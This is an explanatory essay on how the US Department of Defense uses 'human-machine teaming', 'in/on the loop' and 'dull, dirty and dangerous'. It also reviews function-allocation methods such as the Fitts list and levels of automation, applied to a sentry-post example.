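# Human-machine teaming in the US Department of Defense and the division of dull, dirty and dangerous work

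## What does the department mean by human-machine teaming?

Human-machine teaming is the US Department of Defense's name for work that people and machines divide between them. The machine may be a robot, such as a drone that flies alongside a crewed helicopter, or software, such as a program that marks vehicles in surveillance video for an analyst to review. The department hopes to give machines the missions its planners call dull, dirty and dangerous, plus whatever a machine does faster or better than a person. People would keep the work that takes creativity and judgement, including deciding when to use lethal force.

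The Department of Defense has backed the idea with money. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042*, a long-range plan for robots in all the armed services, put the department's funding request for uncrewed systems (aircraft, vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard) at about $4.2 billion for the 2017 fiscal year. But officials and analysts use "teaming" and "collaboration" in several incompatible senses, so a reader who assumes a term means the same thing in two documents can easily misread both. The department now also goes by Department of War, though most of its writing on teaming uses the older name.

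### Doctrine, policy, strategy and concepts

Military organisations publish several kinds of official text, which carry different weight. Doctrine consists of principles that commanders and staffs learn and apply with some judgement. Policy consists of binding rules, such as the department's directive on autonomous weapons. A strategy sets out the aims leaders have chosen and the means of reaching them. A concept describes how forces might fight in the future, and the services must test it before any of it can become doctrine.

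Most of the well-known texts on teaming are strategy, including the speeches in which the vocabulary first took hold and the roadmap, which the Department of Defense describes as "overarching strategic guidance" for the services' uncrewed programmes. An appendix to the roadmap summarises the 2016 *Joint Concept for Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, in which the department envisions robots working in every function of joint operations by 2035 and calls for experiments and war games to achieve this.

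The nearest thing to doctrine is the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), and even that is provisional. The service's announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, presents the note as a "doctrinal bridge" between current policy and emerging needs. These texts therefore contain little about what a soldier must do with a machine and mostly record what officials hoped for.

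### The Third Offset

The vocabulary comes largely from Robert Work, who as deputy secretary of defense was the department's second-ranking official. He was the main advocate of the Third Offset strategy. *Third Offset Strategy*, a summary by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, dates the strategy to December 2014.

In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels in April 2016, Work explained the word "offset." He said the United States would look for some other strength to counter a rival's numbers and would never try to match them tank for tank or person for person, which he thought uneconomical and wrong for a democracy. By his count, it had done this twice. In the 1950s it countered the larger Soviet armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, that threat was no longer credible,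 and from the 1970s the United States turned to guided conventional weapons and the networks that aim them.

The third round was aimed at China and Russia. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) called Russia a resurgent great power and China a rising one that probably posed the more lasting challenge. Both were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons. An American force would therefore have to cross an ocean and break into the theatre against missile salvos as long-ranged, dense and accurate as its own, then fight an equally well-armed enemy, all under heavy cyber attack and jamming. Work saw eastern Ukraine as a preview. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their using the radio. He concluded that war had sped up, and that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy would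 have to help people keep pace.

Work saw that any adversary could buy or copy AI, because companies all over the world were developing it, whereas governments had developed the decisive technologies of the first two offsets. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, a report on a speech he gave in November 2015, he regarded the people in uniform and in the defence workforce as America's greatest advantage. The strategy is about teaming and not simply automation because rivals could copy the software but would struggle to copy the combination of software, trained people and new ways of organising them.

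Such an advantage might not last long. Work often compared his time with the years between the world wars. Every great power then had radios and aircraft, he said in May 2016 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but only the Germans combined them into Blitzkrieg. According to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, a report on that appearance, he added that by 1944 the Allies were doing it better than the Germans. His example suggests that an edge in organisation lasts about four years once the enemy has seen it. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a study from a British and an American think tank, still hope for a lasting edge from traits that authoritarian rivals would find hard to imitate, such as British and American commanders' trust in junior ranks to adapt. They may be right, but no one has yet tested this reliance on military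 culture against China.

The strategy also had no defined end state. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation* contrasts it with the first two offsets, whose end state planners did know. Defense One reported that Work said at the Atlantic Council, "We don't have an endpoint in this."

### The five elements

According to Military.com's *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), Work divided the strategy into five areas: learning machines, human-machine collaboration, assisted human operations, human-machine combat teaming, and network-enabled autonomous weapons. All five were to be part of a "battle network", Work's term for the chain that joins sensors to the commanders who interpret them and then to the weapons. His model was the British air defence of 1940, which ran from radar and lookouts, through command posts on telephone lines, to Spitfires.

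Learning machines are programs that train themselves on large amounts of data. Work's most detailed example concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. He told his Brussels audience that a Silicon Valley algorithm had searched millions of social media posts and assembled a sequence of pictures. The pictures, he said, showed a Russian SA-11 missile battery with all its missiles near the town in question, a contrail rising from the same spot, and the same battery, identified by its serial number, leaving and then crossing into Russia. Work offered this as a model for early warning of covert invasions. But the search took place after the event, when analysts already knew which day and district to look at, so it was an easier problem than early warning.

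Work used "human-machine collaboration" narrowly, to mean a computer helping a person make better decisions faster. In remarks published by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he gave the example of the F-35 fighter's helmet. The aircraft gathers data from all around it, and the computer combines the data into a single picture on the pilot's visor. The pilot then decides what to do.

Assisted human operations meant equipment that improves the individual soldier. Work compared it to the lane-departure warning in a car and predicted that infantry would soon wear electronics with "uploadable combat apps" and displays in front of their eyes. Brookings adds exoskeletons, powered frames that a soldier would wear. This element caused the most confusion. The Military.com report describes it as connecting every pilot, soldier, sailor and Marine to the battle network, while Nextgov's *Pentagon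 wants to go all-in on automation* (2015) describes it as automation that reduces the need for manpower. These aims are different, because giving each soldier a better display does not in itself reduce the number of soldiers.

Human-machine combat teaming meant crewed and uncrewed systems fighting together. The standard example is the Army's plan to fly Apache attack helicopters with Gray Eagle drones. The helicopter's crew controls the drone, which extends the reach of the helicopter's sensors.

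The fifth element, network-enabled autonomous weapons, is the least clear, though its purpose is easy to illustrate. In eastern Ukraine, Work said, Russian jamming of satellite navigation had made Ukrainian drones drop out of the sky, and jamming of fuses had turned artillery shells into duds. The department wanted weapons that would keep working under that kind of attack. But Nextgov reported the weapons as "semi-autonomous" in December 2015, and by September 2016 Work was listing them as "autonomous". That is a large change, because the law and ethics of weapons depend on who picks the target.

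In 2015 Work told reporters an anecdote that shows how easily the boundary blurs. Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, had suggested to him that a pilot might direct four uncrewed wingmen by turning a few knobs. One setting would tell the drone to scan a sector and fire on an aircraft if it received no signal identifying that aircraft as friendly. This resembles teaming because the pilot gives the order, but the machine decides which aircraft to fire on.

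The five elements therefore include more than teaming. Breaking Defense noted at the time that some functions, such as missile-defence lasers and cyber security, would have to run entirely on their own because a person would not have time to step in.

### How the terms drifted

Work distinguished collaboration, in which the computer helped a person think, from combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed machines operated together. He and the people around him often called the two together "human-machine teaming". In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) used the term for any combination of the advantages of people with those of machines, including robotics and AI. Paul Scharre was then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank Work had run before joining the department. He also called the arrangement "centaur warfighting", after the chess players who compete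 with a computer as adviser. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the armed forces had begun by sending robots out alone, had moved on to pairing them with crewed vehicles, and were now adding "cognitive teaming", in which computers and people help each other think. He said most of Work's remarks had been about cognitive teaming.

The roadmap made teaming a part of human-machine collaboration, a term Work had kept for decision aids. Collaboration was one of its four themes, beside interoperability, autonomy and secure networks, and covered both the interfaces through which people operate machines and human-machine teaming. The Department of Defense called collaboration "the ultimate objective" for which interoperability lays the foundation. Work had also linked the two, telling the military journal Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that common data standards between machines were critical if human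 operators were to make timely decisions. On the first page of the collaboration chapter, the department printed Work's remark about machines helping people to "make better decisions faster", apparently without noticing that he meant something narrower by collaboration.

The roadmap defines teaming as "the synchronized employment of soldiers, airmen, marines, sailors, and civilians" with manned and unmanned systems to improve lethality, survivability and situational awareness. This is broad enough to include tank crews, which armies have had since 1916, because it doesn't require the machine to do any part of the job on its own. The roadmap's examples are more informative. The near-term ones are machines that carry loads for troops on foot, uncrewed wingmen that bring extra payloads, and robots that do some maintenance on ships and submarines. Later, the department expects robots to "evolve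 from tools into full teammates", though it acknowledges that the tasks they will take over are "not fully defined as of yet".

Those examples include little software without a vehicle attached, as expected in a plan for uncrewed vehicles. Nurkin and Siegel's main complaint in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023), a paper for the Atlantic Council, was that such software is overlooked. They observed that most people picture teaming as a person directing one to several hundred robots, while the overwhelming majority of interactions between people and AI involve algorithms with no physical form. Their example is Project Maven, a department programme whose software detects and tags objects in imagery so that analysts can decide what to look at first. If the department's definition leaves out such software, its officials will tend to overlook uses in intelligence, logistics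 and office work that may prove useful sooner than drone swarms. Nurkin and Siegel proposed a four-part definition covering the human, the machine, the interaction between them, and the interface through which they interact.

The case for including software is strong, and doing so restores what Work and Scharre meant in 2015. But counting every exchange between a person and a program as teaming would make the term too broad, since it would cover using a spreadsheet. Nurkin and Siegel guard against this by requiring that the machine have "a degree of agency" to make determinations. Kaushal and colleagues offer a more precise test, in which a team exists when a feedback loop changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace with rules of engagement that limit what it does. The drone classifies targets by itself, and its reports change what the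 operator does next. A howitzer and its gunner are not a team under this test, because the howitzer produces no information or behaviour of its own for the gunner to take into account.

Kaushal and colleagues, however, use "collaboration" for cognitive tasks, above all decisions, and "teaming" for tasks in physical space. This is close to Work's pair of terms, but it limits plain "teaming" to physical tasks, whereas Nurkin and Siegel use the word for both kinds. Nurkin and Siegel would therefore describe a staff officer using a planning program as teaming, while Kaushal and colleagues would call it collaboration. Both papers treat full autonomy as something else. According to Kaushal and colleagues, a system that makes its decisions with no human involvement after someone has designed and started it has lost the interdependence that makes a team.

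By the time of the Air Force's doctrine note, last published on 8 April 2025, the emphasis had moved from vehicles to AI. In announcing the note, the Air Force stressed the "critical role" of human-machine teaming and gave two kinds of example: Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, and predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when parts will need attention. This puts robots and software without a body under one subject, much as Nurkin and Siegel had wanted. The Air Force also lists problems, including biased data, weak cyber security and a shortage of people who understand AI, and an appendix helps airmen decide whether to use an AI tool for a given mission. The appendix is a practical advance on the roadmap, which was mostly about how soon to adopt the technology.

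It is unclear whether a joint definition, one that applies to all the services, was in force in October 2026, but it seems unlikely. The roadmap's definition has the widest reach, but it is guidance, not doctrine, and the department's footnote to the passage credits an Army strategy paper. The doctrine note is the Air Force's alone. In 2023, Nurkin and Siegel urged the department to broaden its "definitions", in the plural.

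### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes how closely a person controls what a machine does. The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. If nobody approves or supervises the machine's actions, people are out of the loop, which some documents call "off the loop." Work used cars to explain the underlying idea of delegated authority. A reversing alarm only warns the driver, who has to act. With automatic parking, the driver presses what Work called the "I believe" button and lets the car steer, but can still brake.

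In the roadmap, these terms apply to the control of vehicles. An operator in the loop commands a particular vehicle's path or payload, such as a camera, while an operator on the loop supervises several vehicles at once. The Department of Defense wants the same control station to offer the whole range, including off the loop, so that each person can handle more machines and act less as an operator and more as a "mission manager". Used this way, the terms describe settings that can change during a mission rather than fixed types of drone.

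Air Force officers who test AI tools for battle staffs use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs a team working on the service's command networks, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human in the loop takes part in creating the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts and ranks them, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Under the usual definitions, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. A promise to keep a human "on the loop" can therefore mean that a commander approves every strike, or that the commander could have stopped one if there had been time to notice it.

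The terms are even harder to apply to missile defence. Work told his Brussels audience that in the American conception humans will "always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force". He then described a case in which sixty missiles arrive at once, too many for a person to sort out, and said that the human makes the decision and the machine does exactly what its programmers told it to do. He meant the decision to switch the system on. That is a real choice, which the crew may make hours before the attack, but nobody approves the individual shots. Because the missiles arrive at several times the speed of sound, there may be no time to stop a shot either.

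## Where does "dull, dirty and dangerous" come from, and what does it cover?

Pentagon planning documents used the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" well over a decade before Work's speeches on the Third Offset, at first only for aircraft. The earliest military definition found so far is in an August 2000 study of armed drones by Clark, an Air Force lieutenant colonel. By dull he meant flights of several hours or even days, too long for a pilot's body to endure, such as patrols over a no-fly zone. Dirty missions were those where biological or chemical contamination made it too risky to send a crew. Clark conceded that most combat missions are dangerous, so he singled out the first days of a war, when enemy air defences are likely to be strongest. He thought the mission best suited to drones was suppressing those defences by attacking radars and missile batteries so that other aircraft can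 get through.

Clark probably borrowed the phrase. His passage has a footnote, and only eight months later the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) referred to missions "commonly categorized" this way. Robotics researchers had used the three words since about 1981, according to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026). Japanese has a similar term, "3K" jobs, for work that is *kitanai*, *kiken* and *kitsui* (dirty, dangerous and demanding). It is unclear whether the Pentagon's planners took their phrase from either.

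The idea was in circulation without the slogan. *The Robotic Air Force* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997) described drones as suited to jobs "too boring, hazardous, or expensive for aircrews to fly", and added that pilots could not survive over battlefields full of radiation or chemical agents. That covers all three Ds and adds cost, which the slogan leaves out. Cost was the weakest of the four reasons. In 2001 the Office of the Secretary of Defense called the cost advantage the "most fiercely debated" of all. Its planners estimated that the Global Hawk drone had cost about as much to bring to its first flight in 1998 as the crewed U-2 spy plane had in 1955, after adjustment, and that ground equipment usually used up whatever a manufacturer saved by leaving out the cockpit. The best prospect for saving money was that drone pilots might need fewer practice flights.

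### The 2002 examples

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) reused the phrase and much of the wording around it, and gave an example of each kind of mission. One uncrewed sentry could do the dull work of surveying an area that would otherwise need ten or more human sentries, using several sensors and software that flags movement. Drones could do the dirty work of scouting areas contaminated with radiological, chemical or biological agents without risk to life. Combat drones could take over the dangerous attacks on air defences that crews then flew in EA-6 and F-16 aircraft.

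Only the second example fully matches its label. The first is about saving manpower, since the planners introduced it with a remark about shrinking forces and credited the drone sentry's reach to its vantage point. That argument doesn't depend on sentry duty being dull. The planners said only that a drone "could" do the work of ten human sentries, and they cited no trial. The third example is partly about economy too, because the planners expected combat drones to need fewer supporting aircraft and to release crewed ones for other jobs.

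The more important change from 2001 was that the services were now to treat the roadmap's goals as directive. The 2001 roadmap had been presented as "descriptive, not prescriptive", and had called the advantages of drones "numerous and often subject to debate". By 2002 the reference to debate had gone. The first priority, due by the 2010 fiscal year, was a combat drone for the "dangerous" work of attacking air defences.

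The department did not treat the phrase as a limit on how drones could be used. Dyke Weatherington, deputy head of its drone planning task force, presented the roadmap to the press in March 2003. He saw potential value in drones across "virtually every mission area", according to DVIDS's *Pentagon Plans Heavy Investment in UAV Development* (2003), an official news release.

### The 2005 cases

Three years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) called "dull, dirty and dangerous" a "familiar saying" and noted that it presupposes the human is, or should be, the limiting factor in a mission. The roadmap attributed the continued use of crews on such missions to either tradition or inadequate technology. It favored machines for dull missions because they stay alert for longer. For dirty and dangerous missions, it argued that losing a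 machine takes fewer lives and does less political damage, and that the mission is also more likely to succeed. It then offered historical cases that it said validated the saying.

Their example of dull work comes from the Kosovo conflict of 1999. For 34 days, B-2 bombers flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia. A third pilot joined the usual crew of two, but fatigue was still the main worry of unit commanders, who guessed that 40 hours would have been the limit. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the armed forces, later concluded that each aircraft might need four crews instead of two, unless the bombers could use foreign bases. But the Air Force had few B-2s on which to train the extra crews, so it would have had to double its training flights or give each pilot so few hours that skills suffered. The planners contrasted this with the Predator drone, which crews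 in the United States had flown over Afghanistan and Iraq on day-long missions almost continuously for nearly two years.

This is a good argument for drones, but it has little to do with the alertness of machines. Predator crews worked a four-hour duty cycle and stayed fresh because somebody relieved them, which nobody could do for a B-2 pilot over the Atlantic. A drone of that period still needed a pilot at the controls, and the Air Force later switched to the term "remotely piloted aircraft" because, according to the Mitchell Institute (2017), people had taken "unmanned" to mean that the aircraft ran themselves. RAND's alternative, a base closer to Serbia, would have made the same bombing mission shorter and less dull, so the dullness came partly from distance.

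Sampling nuclear clouds is an example of dirty work. From 1946 to 1948, the Air Force and the Navy flew uncrewed B-17 bombers and F6F fighters into the clouds within minutes of a test explosion to collect radioactive samples. Ground crews hosed down the aircraft and removed the samples with mechanical arms to limit their exposure. The method evidently worked, but in 1948 the Air Force decided that the risk to aircrews was "manageable" and sent pilots back into the clouds in F-84 jets, wearing 60-pound lead suits. Some of these pilots died because the suits trapped them after a crash, and others died from the long-term effects of radiation. Crewed sampling flights continued into the 1990s.

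The order of events is somewhat uncertain. According to *Unmanned Aviation*, a history of drones, pilots in lead-lined suits were already flying over Bikini Atoll straight after the 1946 tests, and radiation sickness followed. If that is right, crewed and uncrewed flights overlapped from the start, and pilots did not simply take over from drones in 1948. Either way, the Air Force had a machine that could do the job and still used pilots. The clouds were no less radioactive in 1948 than in 1946, but the Air Force had changed how much exposure it would accept for its pilots. Later officials disagreed with that decision. In 2001 the Office of the Secretary of Defense described the radiation that pilots encountered on such flights in the late 1940s as "life-threatening".

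The planners used reconnaissance as their example of dangerous work. They wrote that the 3rd Reconnaissance Group lost 25 per cent of its pilots in North Africa during the Second World War, compared with 5 per cent of bomber crews over Germany. They gave no source or period for either figure, so the two may not be comparable. One group in one theatre is also a small sample to compare with a whole bombing campaign.

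On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and the United States stopped flying crewed reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory. The planners commented that a risk acceptable on 1 May had become unacceptable, "politically and militarily", on 2 May. The United States lost 23 crewed aircraft and 179 airmen on reconnaissance missions during the Cold War, some of them before Powers was shot down, but his capture pushed the Air Force into developing drones for the work. Seven of these drones went down over China between 1965 and 1971, and according to the planners hardly anyone noticed. This was probably due in part to secrecy, since Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* describes how the Air Force had operated drones since the early 1960s for the National Reconnaissance Office, whose existence was secret. In the planners' view, the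 capture of the 24 people aboard a Navy EP-3 in 2001 showed that crewed reconnaissance was still dangerous in peacetime.

Powers and the EP-3's crew all survived. Both incidents were so damaging because a foreign government was holding Americans. The planners knew this, and elsewhere in the same document they praised drones for pursuing terrorists without offering them "a potential captive". Their evidence about deaths comes from their other example, attacks on air defences and on ground targets, where they wrote that loss rates had been highest in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli wars. They gave no figures for this either, but it is the better argument because it concerns how often crews die.

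The cases therefore support one of the stated reasons well, since losing a machine does mean fewer deaths and less political damage. But they also undermine the idea that "dirty" and "dangerous" simply describe missions. In 1948 officials judged a known hazard acceptable, and in 1960 they stopped accepting a hazard that was much the same as the day before. The labels depend partly on the task and partly on a judgement about people and politics, which can change even when the task doesn't.

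Public opinion is a large part of that judgement. Major General Michael Kostelnik told Clark that Americans had broadly accepted the loss of hundreds of people a week in Vietnam as part of war. After the Gulf War of 1991, in which well under 200 Americans were killed, he thought society expected overwhelming victories with no losses. A Hoover Institution history of uncrewed weapons traces the belief that technology could replace human loss to officers who had fought in Vietnam and watched a casualty-averse public react to the war on television. On this account, the range of missions that count as dangerous grows as wars become safer, because each victory with few deaths lowers the number of deaths the public will accept in the next war.

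But public aversion alone did not keep drones in service. Clark found that the Air Force had ended all its drone programmes by 1979. Flying over a well-defended enemy was no safer than before, but the Vietnam War was over, and crewed aircraft and cruise missiles had priority for funding. One drone was supposed to cost $35 million but cost more than $200 million, and it was obsolete before it flew a mission.

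The planners also claimed that a drone is more likely to succeed, but none of their cases compares success rates, and drones at the time crashed often. According to Clark, most of those lost over Bosnia had suffered mechanical failures. In 2002, the Office of the Secretary of Defense made it one of ten priority goals to bring the accident rate of larger drones below 20 per 100,000 flight hours by 2009, so the rate was evidently higher than that. A stealthy drone might well survive where an F-16 would not, but in 2005 that was still a prediction.

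### What researchers mean by the words

The phrase has since spread far beyond the Pentagon, and few people who use it explain it. Nakajima and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed robotics papers that mention dull, dirty and dangerous work, and kept 919 published between 1980 and 2024. Only 25 of them (2.7 per cent) define any of the three words, and 80 (8.7 per cent) name a job as an example. Those 80 papers name 96 different jobs, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. About a fifth of the 919 cite a source for the phrase, but only 15 of the cited works contain a definition.

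The study is limited because one author did the labelling by hand and the team left out books, reports and government documents, so its percentages describe academic robotics and not the department. Still, several of the definitions the team found are military, and they don't agree. In one, dull refers to complacency and the limits of human attention. In another, it means low-workload tasks, such as watching a fixed location, and its writers warn that a drone without close control or sophisticated autonomy may miss whatever turns up there. A French contribution from 2015 extends "dangerous" to situations that need quick reactions, so that a machine can act against a target before the target can harm the machine's owner. Clark's definition is the oldest the team found.

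Nakajima and colleagues think this vagueness gives roboticists a false sense that they agree on which jobs they should automate. They propose taking definitions from the social sciences instead. Dangerous work, for example, is work that results in injury or the risk of harm, which statisticians usually measure as injuries per 10,000 workers. They warn against relying on one measure in one year, because a few deaths in a tiny occupation such as elephant training produce a very high rate. The warning also applies to the pilots lost in North Africa.

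The social scientists define dull work as repetitive work that leaves the worker little autonomy, whereas the military meaning is mostly about length. A B-2 pilot flying to Serbia had a long and exhausting mission but not an especially repetitive one. A Predator operator who watches the same road shift after shift fits the social scientists' definition better. If so, the drone solved the problem of fatigue by creating a duller job than the one it replaced. Nakajima and colleagues make a related point about driverless cars, which depend on remote staff most of the public had never heard of.

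Their definition of dirty work is the furthest from the Pentagon's. Following a sociological tradition that goes back to 1962, they count work as dirty if it carries a physical, social or moral taint. Physical taint comes from handling things like rubbish, human waste or death, and their examples include janitors, morticians and soldiers. Social taint comes from serving others or from dealing with stigmatised people, as prison officers do. Moral taint comes from work that people regard as sinful, deceptive or intrusive. Military planners use "dirty" only for contamination, which is a small part of physical taint. By the wider definition, guarding prisoners of war is dirty work, and so, arguably, are interrogating them and secretly watching someone's house for days. A drone can keep its crew out of a radioactive cloud, but a person still has to operate the camera and watch, and the surveillance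 is no less intrusive.

The wider definition helps less with choosing what to automate, since the department doesn't pick drone missions by how much stigma they carry. The team's insistence on asking workers about their jobs is more useful. In the studies they review, refuse collectors have a dangerous, low-status job but value its variety and the company of their crew. A truck with a mechanical arm spares their backs but leaves one driver alone in the cab. Military pilots have had similar objections. Major Hilton Nunez, a helicopter pilot who commanded six Hunter drones in Iraq, said in Government Executive's 2004 article *War of Machines* that many pilots fiercely opposed drones because they feared losing their jobs. Yet pilot is among the jobs that robotics papers most often give as examples of work people would want to be rid of.

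### Tasks that fit none of the three words

Some of the best arguments for uncrewed systems concern performance rather than boredom, contamination or risk. Without a pilot on board, an aircraft could make turns at 20 times the force of gravity or fly upside down for long periods, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1997. It can also be smaller and lighter, by about 40 per cent according to Clark, who noted that designers can make an aircraft much harder for radar to detect when they don't have to fit in a cockpit.

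Speed is another such reason. The crew facing Work's sixty missiles would be in the same danger if people did the sorting, so danger is not the reason to use a machine. Much of the software in the department's plans is similar. Labelling thousands of hours of surveillance video is dull, but the F-35 helmet does a calculation that people were not doing before. Tasks like the helmet's belong to the category of work that machines do faster or better than people, which is much broader than the three Ds.

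Planners have also tended to stretch the words to cover new missions. *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the 2005 roadmap's forecasts included uncrewed airlift, long-range strike and even air-to-air combat. A long cargo flight is dull in the sense that any long flight is. From 2007 the roadmaps also covered ground vehicles and ships. Sirak's Defense Daily report on the 2007 edition quoted its finding that commanders still wanted uncrewed systems most for reconnaissance.

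Danger also varies within a single mission. According to a historical study by the U.S. Air Force, crewed aircraft and satellites could take reconnaissance pictures of Bosnia and Serbia from high altitude in the 1990s, and commanders needed drones only lower down, where air defences put pilots at greater risk. The study recommended using drones to supplement crewed aircraft, not to replace them.

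Air combat is among the most dangerous jobs, but the Air Force still wanted its pilots to do it. General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff and a fighter pilot, told Government Executive in 2004 that drones were best at what crewed aircraft could not do, such as watching an area for more than 24 hours. He did not expect an uncrewed aircraft to take on other fighters any time soon, and he warned against giving up the advantage that the Air Force's skilled pilots gave it. Jumper was comparing how well a person and a machine would each do the job, and none of the three Ds describes that.

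## How is it decided which tasks go to machines and which to people?

General Jumper compared how well a pilot and a drone would each do a job. Researchers made the same kind of comparison when they first tried to divide the parts of a task between people and machines, a problem they call function allocation. Since 1951 they have devised several methods for it, which can give different answers for the same job.

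A sentry post shows the differences. One soldier might be on night duty at the edge of a base, overlooking a track used by villagers, goats and friendly patrols. The post has thermal cameras, vibration sensors buried beside the track, and software that processes their signals. The soldier also has a floodlight, a loudspeaker and a radio link to a reaction force, a squad that waits nearby to respond to alarms. Together, the soldier and the equipment have to notice movement, work out what is moving, decide what to do and do it. The planners who wrote in 2002 that one drone could do the work of ten sentries said little about how to divide these jobs.

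### The Fitts list

The best-known method comes from a plan for air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). In it, Fitts and nine other psychologists advised a US government board on what controllers and pilots should do as the system became more automatic. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting very faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculation and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once.

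Some of these entries rested on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see the instrument panel. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Other entries were guesses. The psychologists described some of their answers as "little better than informed opinions" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

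A designer who applied the list literally to the sentry post would give the watching to the sensors, because it is long and repetitive, and leave the soldier to work out who was there and whether it mattered. But the psychologists also considered people poor monitors of machines, so they wanted people to have active, interesting jobs while machines checked on them. They named military lookout posts as a place to test this idea. Under this arrangement, the soldier would keep watching and walking the track, and the software would sound a warning if someone came close and the soldier had not reacted.

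The list also goes out of date. In 1951, recognising patterns was the soldier's strongest advantage over machines. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions* (Ray, Forgey and Mathias, 2020), an article by three American officers, reported that many programs in an annual image-recognition contest had reached 97.3 per cent accuracy, far above the average person's. Contest photographs are usually clearer than a thermal image of a figure behind a bush, so the soldier may still be better at this post. The designer would have to test both the soldier and the software with these cameras on this hillside, and repeat the test whenever the software changed.

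### Levels of automation

Fitts and his colleagues had also sketched four possible control systems: fully automatic, automatic with a human monitor, semi-automatic with people doing the critical parts, and human control with better displays and computers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, produced a much finer scale while studying remotely controlled vehicles that search for and recover objects under the sea. No robot of the time could do such one-off jobs by itself. They therefore favoured adding modest computer help and leaving the planning to a person, and they needed a way to describe how much help the computer gave. In its best-known form, the scale has ten levels:

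1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then has to inform the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
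9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer chooses and acts with no part for the person at all.

In the Pentagon's vocabulary, a person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. At the sentry post, level 5 means that the software proposes calling the reaction force and the soldier presses a button to agree. At level 6, the software calls the force after, say, 20 seconds unless the soldier cancels. At level 7, the software tells the soldier only after the force is on its way.

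A single number does not describe the whole post, though. The sensors may do all the detecting while the soldier does all the deciding, and a designer who averaged the two would learn nothing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by grading four stages of work separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The designer judges each grade mainly by its effect on the person, including the mental workload, how well the person understands the situation, whether the person becomes complacent, and whether skills fade. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how much a mistake would cost. For the sentry post, the result might look like this:

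| Stage | Division of work at the post | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors cover the track all night | High |
| Analysing | Software labels each movement as a person, animal or vehicle, and the soldier can open the raw picture | Fairly high |
| Deciding | The soldier chooses whether to ignore, challenge or report | Low |
| Acting | On the soldier's order, the system aims the floodlight and sends the location to the reaction force | High |

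The soldier should keep the deciding stage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the software detects 95 per cent of intruders and raises one false alarm an hour, a night's watch lasts 12 hours, and an intruder comes once in 100 nights. Over 100 nights the software would raise 1,200 false alarms and probably detect the single intruder. If it called the reaction force every time, the squad would turn out 1,200 times for nothing and would soon stop hurrying. Checking each alarm for a minute first would take the soldier 12 minutes a night. By contrast, the machine should decide how to respond to Work's sixty incoming missiles, because a minute's delay could lose the ship.

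The stages are harder to separate in practice than in the table. If the software labels a crawling man as a goat, the soldier may never open the picture, so the software has in effect made the decision during the analysing stage. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should move away from artificial experiments and toward the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Grading by stage is still a clear improvement on a single level, because the designer must say which part of the job the software is doing.

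### The case against levels

Pentagon planners had meanwhile turned the levels into a series of steps for developing uncrewed vehicles. A Defense Science Board task force of independent advisers told the department to abandon the levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and had seen the services spend time and money arguing over definitions.

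According to one critique, planners misread Sheridan's levels, which he meant as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment in a mission. The planners treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. But a mission consists of many functions that run at the same time and change as it goes on, so the same system can be at several levels at once.

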